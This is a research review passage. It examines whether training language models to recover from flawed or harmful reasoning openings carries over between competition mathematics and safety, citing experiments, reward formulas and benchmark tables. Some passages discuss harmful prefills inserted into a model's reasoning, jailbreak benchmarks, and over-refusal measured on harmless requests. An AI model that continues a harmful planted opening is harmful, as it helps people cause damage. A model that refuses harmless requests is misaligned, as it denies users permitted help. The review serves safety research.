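These AIME scores are averages over single attempts, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Adding prefills changed MATH500 accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, while some AIME scores rose and others fell. Zhou and colleagues, who also trained without mathematics, found that RECAP raised GSM8K accuracy from 85.44% to 86.13% in one model and from 81.58% to 81.73% in the other. The training clearly doesn't make models worse at mathematics, but there is no consistent sign that it makes them better.

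The gain Peng and colleagues report may therefore depend on having mathematics in the same training run. Prefills change which safety prompts DAPO keeps and how large their updates are, which could affect how well the model learns from the mathematics problems alongside them. This is speculative, but replacing the counter-aligned prefills with safe ones in the full mixture could test it. If the mathematics gain remained, it couldn't have come from learning to escape bad reasoning.

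None of these benchmarks tests recovery, because the model starts every problem from scratch. Peng and colleagues inserted weak mathematical reasoning into the untrained models, but they report no such test of the trained ones in the paper or its appendices. Their results therefore don't answer the main question, which is whether training on unsafe reasoning helps a model recover from corrupted mathematics.

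The missing test would take little extra work, since the models, the problems and the weak openings already exist. It should use the roughly 111 MATH500 problems that R1-1.5B got wrong, because across all of MATH500 that model's openings lowered R1-8B's accuracy by only one point before training, which leaves almost nothing to recover. It should keep only the problems that the larger models reliably solve unaided, and check that the mistake appears within the inserted words. It would then compare RECAP with the same training without prefills, sampling many continuations at several lengths, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* does for models trained on mathematics. R1-14B would be the better of the two trained models to use, because the weak openings lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points.

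The test would also need correct openings. Every prefill in RECAP's training leads toward a wrong response, so a model might learn to distrust any reasoning already begun for it. Such a model would recover well from "24 × 7 = 158" but might also abandon "24 × 7 = 168". If the RECAP-trained model kept the correct line and replaced the wrong one more often than the comparison model did, that would be real evidence that safety training transfers to mathematics.

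Peng and colleagues suggest mathematical reasoning for future work and expect it to be harder. Many lines of reasoning can lead to a right or a wrong answer, and the researchers consider it an open question which flawed ones are useful for training.

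## Training on wrong mathematics, and whether it reaches safety

Peng and colleagues left open which kinds of flawed mathematical reasoning are worth training on. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* by applying RECAP's idea to competition problems.

### One planted error per problem

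For each problem, Amjith and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a first step with exactly one mistake. Some were calculation errors, such as flipped signs and dropped terms, and others were reasoning errors, such as misapplied rules and unjustified conclusions. In one example, the first step gives each interior angle of a regular polygon with $n$ sides as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of $180(n-2)/n$. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to continue from these openings, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained a comparison model on the same problems without the flawed openings.

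| Qwen3-4B, 100 test problems | Right answers, nothing inserted (%) | Right answers after a flawed first step (%) | Recovery gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41 | 19 | 22 |
| Practice on calculation errors | 37 | 21 | 16 |
| Practice on reasoning errors | 38 | 23 | 15 |
| Practice on both | 41 | 24 | 17 |

Amjith and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from reasoning errors because it has to judge whether a step is valid, not just redo a sum. But the scores after a flawed first step range only from 19 to 24 problems out of 100, each with a standard error of about four points. As they acknowledge, the error bars overlap, so the experiment can't show which kind of error the model learns more from. The training was also limited to 150 steps, with two attempts per problem.

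Ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the recovery gap, because the model got better at problems it started itself but not at problems with a flawed start. This result is tentative because it comes from only 100 problems, but a larger study found something similar.

### Starting from the model's own rare failures

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, the model itself generates the flawed openings, on problems it nearly always solves. R1-1.5B attempted each of 7,500 training problems 128 times and solved 2,147 of them between 121 and 127 times each.

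Ordinary reinforcement learning gets little from such problems, because a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail teaches the model nothing. With 16 attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}.$$

For a problem that the model solves 127 times in 128, this is 88%. For one it solves half the time, it is practically zero. The researchers therefore took one wrong solution to each of the 2,147 problems and cut it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They estimated how often the model succeeded when continuing from each cut, and trained it from the cut where that rate was closest to 50%. A version that needed less computation always cut the solution at a fixed point, such as halfway.

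Training the model to recover from wrong openings raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the wrong openings gave 40.7%. Training on an equal number of new problems, which the model solved about half the time, gave 44.0%. This last model is a useful control because it was about as good at mathematics as the model trained to recover.

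The recovery test used 131 problems. Each model continued from parts of its own wrong solutions and, separately, from parts of its own correct ones.

| Right answers (%) | Nothing inserted | First 30% of a wrong solution | First 30% of a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Same problems, no wrong openings | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| New, harder problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
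| Wrong openings, cut at 50% success | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Wrong openings, cut halfway | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

Every model's accuracy fell as the wrong opening grew from 10% to 90% of the solution. The two models that had practised on wrong openings declined more slowly and kept their advantage across the range. When the wrong opening made up 30% of the solution, the model that practised on harder problems lost 16.9 points, compared with 12.0 before training. Better mathematical ability therefore doesn't imply better recovery, which is another reason not to read much into RECAP's small gains on mathematics benchmarks.

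The comparison is weakened because each model continued its own wrong solutions. If the trained models' remaining wrong solutions go wrong later, the first 30% contains less to recover from. Giving every model the same openings would rule this out.

Practice on wrong openings also reduced the benefit of a right opening, from 20 points to about 12 (last column). All the training openings came from failed solutions, so the models may have learned to rely less on any opening. In the version with cuts at 50% success, the loss from a wrong opening shrank by 46% and the gain from a right one by 40%, which is close to what would happen if the model distrusted all openings equally. The halfway version looks more selective, with reductions of 72% and 38%, but 131 problems are too few to be confident that the two versions differ.

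This matters for safety because a model that distrusts existing text indiscriminately would be less influenced by it, as in the third hypothesis, and so might also be less likely to continue a harmful opening. There would be no such reason to expect a safety benefit if the model had only learned to spot mathematical mistakes.

Wrong openings also seem to stop helping once a model has trained on them. Further training on the original ones brought no improvement, but a second round with new failures from the improved model raised the benchmark average from 44.5% to 45.0%. *Self-ReSET* refreshed its store of unsafe reasoning for the same reason.

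### Fine-tuning on successful recoveries

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, teach recovery without reinforcement learning. R1-7B and R1-14B attempted 3,000 problems eight times each. The researchers cut the wrong solutions in half, had the model continue each one five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model to minimise

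$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(c_i \mid x, w, c_{<i}).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $w$ is the first half of the wrong solution, and $c$ is the successful continuation, with $n$ tokens. The sum covers only $c$, so $w$ serves only as context, like the harmful openings in the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. Unlike in those examples, the model generated the successful continuations itself.

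Training on recovery examples raised R1-7B's score on the 2025 AIME from 30.0% to 37.5%, while fine-tuning on an equal number of its own fully correct solutions raised it to 34.7%. Across both models and seven benchmarks, recovery examples beat correct solutions by 0.3 to 3.3 points. The advantage extended to one coding benchmark, where it was 1.5 and 2.2 points for the two models, although all the training problems were mathematical.

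These gains may come from practice on harder problems rather than from learning to recover. Recovery examples exist only for problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, while correct solutions come disproportionately from easier problems, so the recovery examples are probably harder on average. In the failure-prefix experiment, practice on harder problems was enough to raise R1-1.5B's scores.

Chen and colleagues also argue that training on correct solutions eventually stops helping. R1-7B's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 35.3% to 30.0% as the number of correct solutions grew from 8,000 to 10,000. But the score with their own method fell similarly, from 40.0% to 33.3%, when they used only first-round recoveries. It reached 43.3% at 10,000 examples only when they added a second round, built from attempts that had failed to recover in the first, so new and harder material may matter as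 much as including mistakes.

Their evidence that the model corrects itself more often is a count of phrases. On the 2024 AIME, it wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 for the model trained on correct solutions. Planting errors in the model's reasoning would be a better test, since a model can express doubt and then confirm the wrong answer, as R1-32B did with Janet's eggs.

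### Why longer reasoning isn't the whole explanation

Training might improve recovery simply by making a model write more, which gives it more chances to notice a mistake. *Steepest Paths First* tests this explanation with its 193 pairs of openings that differ in one digit. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B with its thinking block left empty. Its reinforcement learning used ordinary mathematics problems and no corrupted openings.

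The researchers needed a way to lengthen the model's answers without rewarding it for right ones. They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect what the model writes:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

The average runs over the model's own answers $y$ to problems $x$, so it requires no answer key. Moving the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the output probabilities by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 v^{\top} F v$. The researchers shifted the weights along the most sensitive direction, using a trained model to set the size of the shift. Average answer length grew from 585 to 2,438 tokens, and accuracy on ordinary problems rose by 14 points.

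| Qwen3-0.6B | Right answers after one altered digit (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 8.8 |
| Longer answers only | 17.9 |
| Longer answers only, double shift | 7.3 |
| 100 steps of reinforcement learning, three runs | 42.9–52.6 |

In the run with detailed length data, answers averaged between 2,400 and 2,900 tokens from step 20 on, about the same as after the single shift. Reinforcement learning therefore produced more than twice the single shift's recovery rate at similar answer lengths. With the double shift, recovery fell because the model drifted or ran out of tokens.

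The change in recovery later in training is even harder to explain by answer length. The researchers split the weight changes between steps 20 and 100 into a part along the six most sensitive directions and a remainder. In one run, adding only the remainder to the step-20 model shortened its answers by 25% and raised recovery from 25.7% to 39.1%. Adding only the part along the six directions lengthened the answers without improving recovery.

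Length still helps, since the single shift doubled the recovery rate. After 40 steps, the two parts together raised recovery by 5 to 7 points more than the sum of their separate effects in two of the three runs. Recovery seems to require both longer answers and a learned tendency to use the extra length to correct mistakes. The experiment tests only one way of lengthening answers, and another might produce more checking.

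The trained model doesn't seem to recover by discarding the opening and starting again. If it did, it should often say so, but it said so in only 0.9% to 3.3% of recoveries. In about half, it cited the altered digit within the first 500 characters. Memorised phrases of self-correction can't account for the improvement either, since recovery still rose from 7.8% to between 40.1% and 46.1% among continuations without such a phrase.

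Ordinary reinforcement learning greatly improved recovery here but not in the two earlier experiments. The starting models may explain this. Qwen3-0.6B with an empty thinking block had a lot of room to improve at checking its work, while R1-1.5B had already been trained on DeepSeek's long reasoning traces. A single altered digit is also easier to recover from than a large part of a failed solution.

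### Whether reasoning skill carries over to safety

The evidence on transfer to safety is indirect, because none of the studies described here trains a model on corrupted mathematics and then tests it on harmful prefills. Two models from the failure-prefix experiment are equally good at mathematics but differ in recovery. Comparing them on harmful prefills would probably show little, because R1-1.5B seldom gives a safe reply even to plain harmful requests, which leaves few safe replies for a prefill to disrupt.

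Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, examined whether reasoning models explore harmful ideas and then turn back, as they can after a wrong step in mathematics. They gave four open-weight models, including Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, 1,000 disguised harmful requests. An automatic classifier scored the reasoning and reply for harm. Most of the reasoning fell in the least harmful of five bands. More harmful reasoning tended to come with a more harmful reply.

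Yet Qwen3-4B corrected most of the errors planted in its MATH500 reasoning in experiments by Phan and colleagues, so a model that can correct mathematical errors doesn't seem guaranteed to abandon a harmful plan. But in this test the model wrote the harmful reasoning itself. A disguised request that misleads the model while it reasons will probably also mislead it when it replies, so the two scores would rise together even in a model that recovers well from unsafe text when the request is undisguised.

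Kim and Kumar then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to enter harmful reasoning and leave it again. If $M$ is the classifier's highest harm score for a passage, from 0 to 1, the rewards on a harmful request are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\big(M(\text{reasoning}),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_{\text{reply}} = 1 - M(\text{reply}).$$

Each reward applies only to the tokens in its own part. The cap of 0.3 keeps the model from earning more reward by making its reasoning increasingly harmful. To test recovery, the researchers replaced the start of the model's reasoning with several harmful sentences written by a model that no longer refused.

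| Safety of the reply after harmful reasoning (0 to 1) | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, for comparison | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Reward for a safe reply only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both rewards, applied to the whole output | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Both rewards, each applied to its own part | 0.901 | 0.815 |

Training models to turn back added three to five points on these two sets of harmful requests. This is direct evidence about harmful prefills, and it supports training on the kind of recovery one wants. But the training was itself safety training, so the result doesn't show whether training on mathematics could replace it.

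### Safety after training on trick questions

The best evidence for transfer from reasoning to safety comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*. They trained three models on 72,000 trick questions from a Chinese internet forum. A typical question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed, but the short distance makes walking tempting. The model answers each question itself, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy that has received an explanation of the trick.

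| Unsafe or borderline replies, WildJailbreak (%) | R1-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| Trick questions | 72 | 64 | 47 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 83 | 74 | 65 |
| Trick questions, then safety fine-tuning | 73 | 53 | 41 |

Across three safety benchmarks, training on trick questions alone reduced unsafe or borderline replies in eight of nine comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. After the same safety fine-tuning, models first trained on trick questions did better than models given only the safety fine-tuning in all nine comparisons, by 12.0 points on average. Training on trick questions alone also slightly reduced refusals of XSTest's harmless requests in all three models, so the models hadn't simply become more likely to refuse. With safety fine-tuning added, however, they refused 0.8 to 2.0 points more of those requests than models given only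 the safety fine-tuning.

The tricks may not have caused the improvement. The data included 681 safety-related questions, and Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the training without them. Those questions made up under 1% of the data, but Qi and colleagues changed Llama-2's behaviour substantially with only 256 safety recovery examples. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on ordinary questions with the same method, and they ran each training configuration only once per model.

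Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to harmful prefills. The tests used disguised requests, and the models began their own replies. In the reasoning traces, training on trick questions made almost no difference to how often a model with safety fine-tuning identified what the user wanted. It did add 14 to 16 percentage points to the share of traces in which a safety rule guided the reasoning before any harmful planning. That benefit comes before planning begins, but a harmful prefill supplies a plan already under way. Trick questions also put the mistake in the user's message, where models already find mistakes more easily than in their own turn.

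### Limited transfer between reasoning tasks

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that learning to revise generalizes far, even to other reasoning tasks. A model answers a question, the user withdraws a piece of evidence, and the model answers again. For instance, a rule may favour candidate B because B has priority. If the user withdraws that priority but B also has the highest score, B is still the right choice. On this simple task, ten models gave the right second answer 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same.

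Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the selection task and tested them on two logic benchmarks, FOLIO and ProofWriter, and on bAbI, which requires tracking a changing situation. For comparison, they trained separate versions of the models on each of those benchmarks.

| Average change in accuracy (points) | Answer should stay: same task / selection task | Answer should change: same task / selection task |
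|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | +36.1 / +6.0 | +2.3 / −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 / +2.0 | +33.7 / +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 / +5.8 | +44.7 / +5.1 |

The transfer was small and uneven. On FOLIO questions whose answers should have stayed the same, one Gemma model gained 23.4 points from training on the selection task, while a Llama model lost 10.8. Arithmetic and harmful requests have less in common than these tasks do, so we might expect even less transfer between them.

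But this training used only one artificial task and taught final answers without written reasoning. Tsui's fine-tuning used full traces with corrections from several subjects, and it did carry over to mathematical errors. Varied examples that spell out the correction may therefore transfer better than bare answers to one kind of question.

Park and colleagues also don't measure recovery from a harmful prefill. In their task, the user tells the model in a new message that something has changed. After a prefill, the model has to change course without being told.
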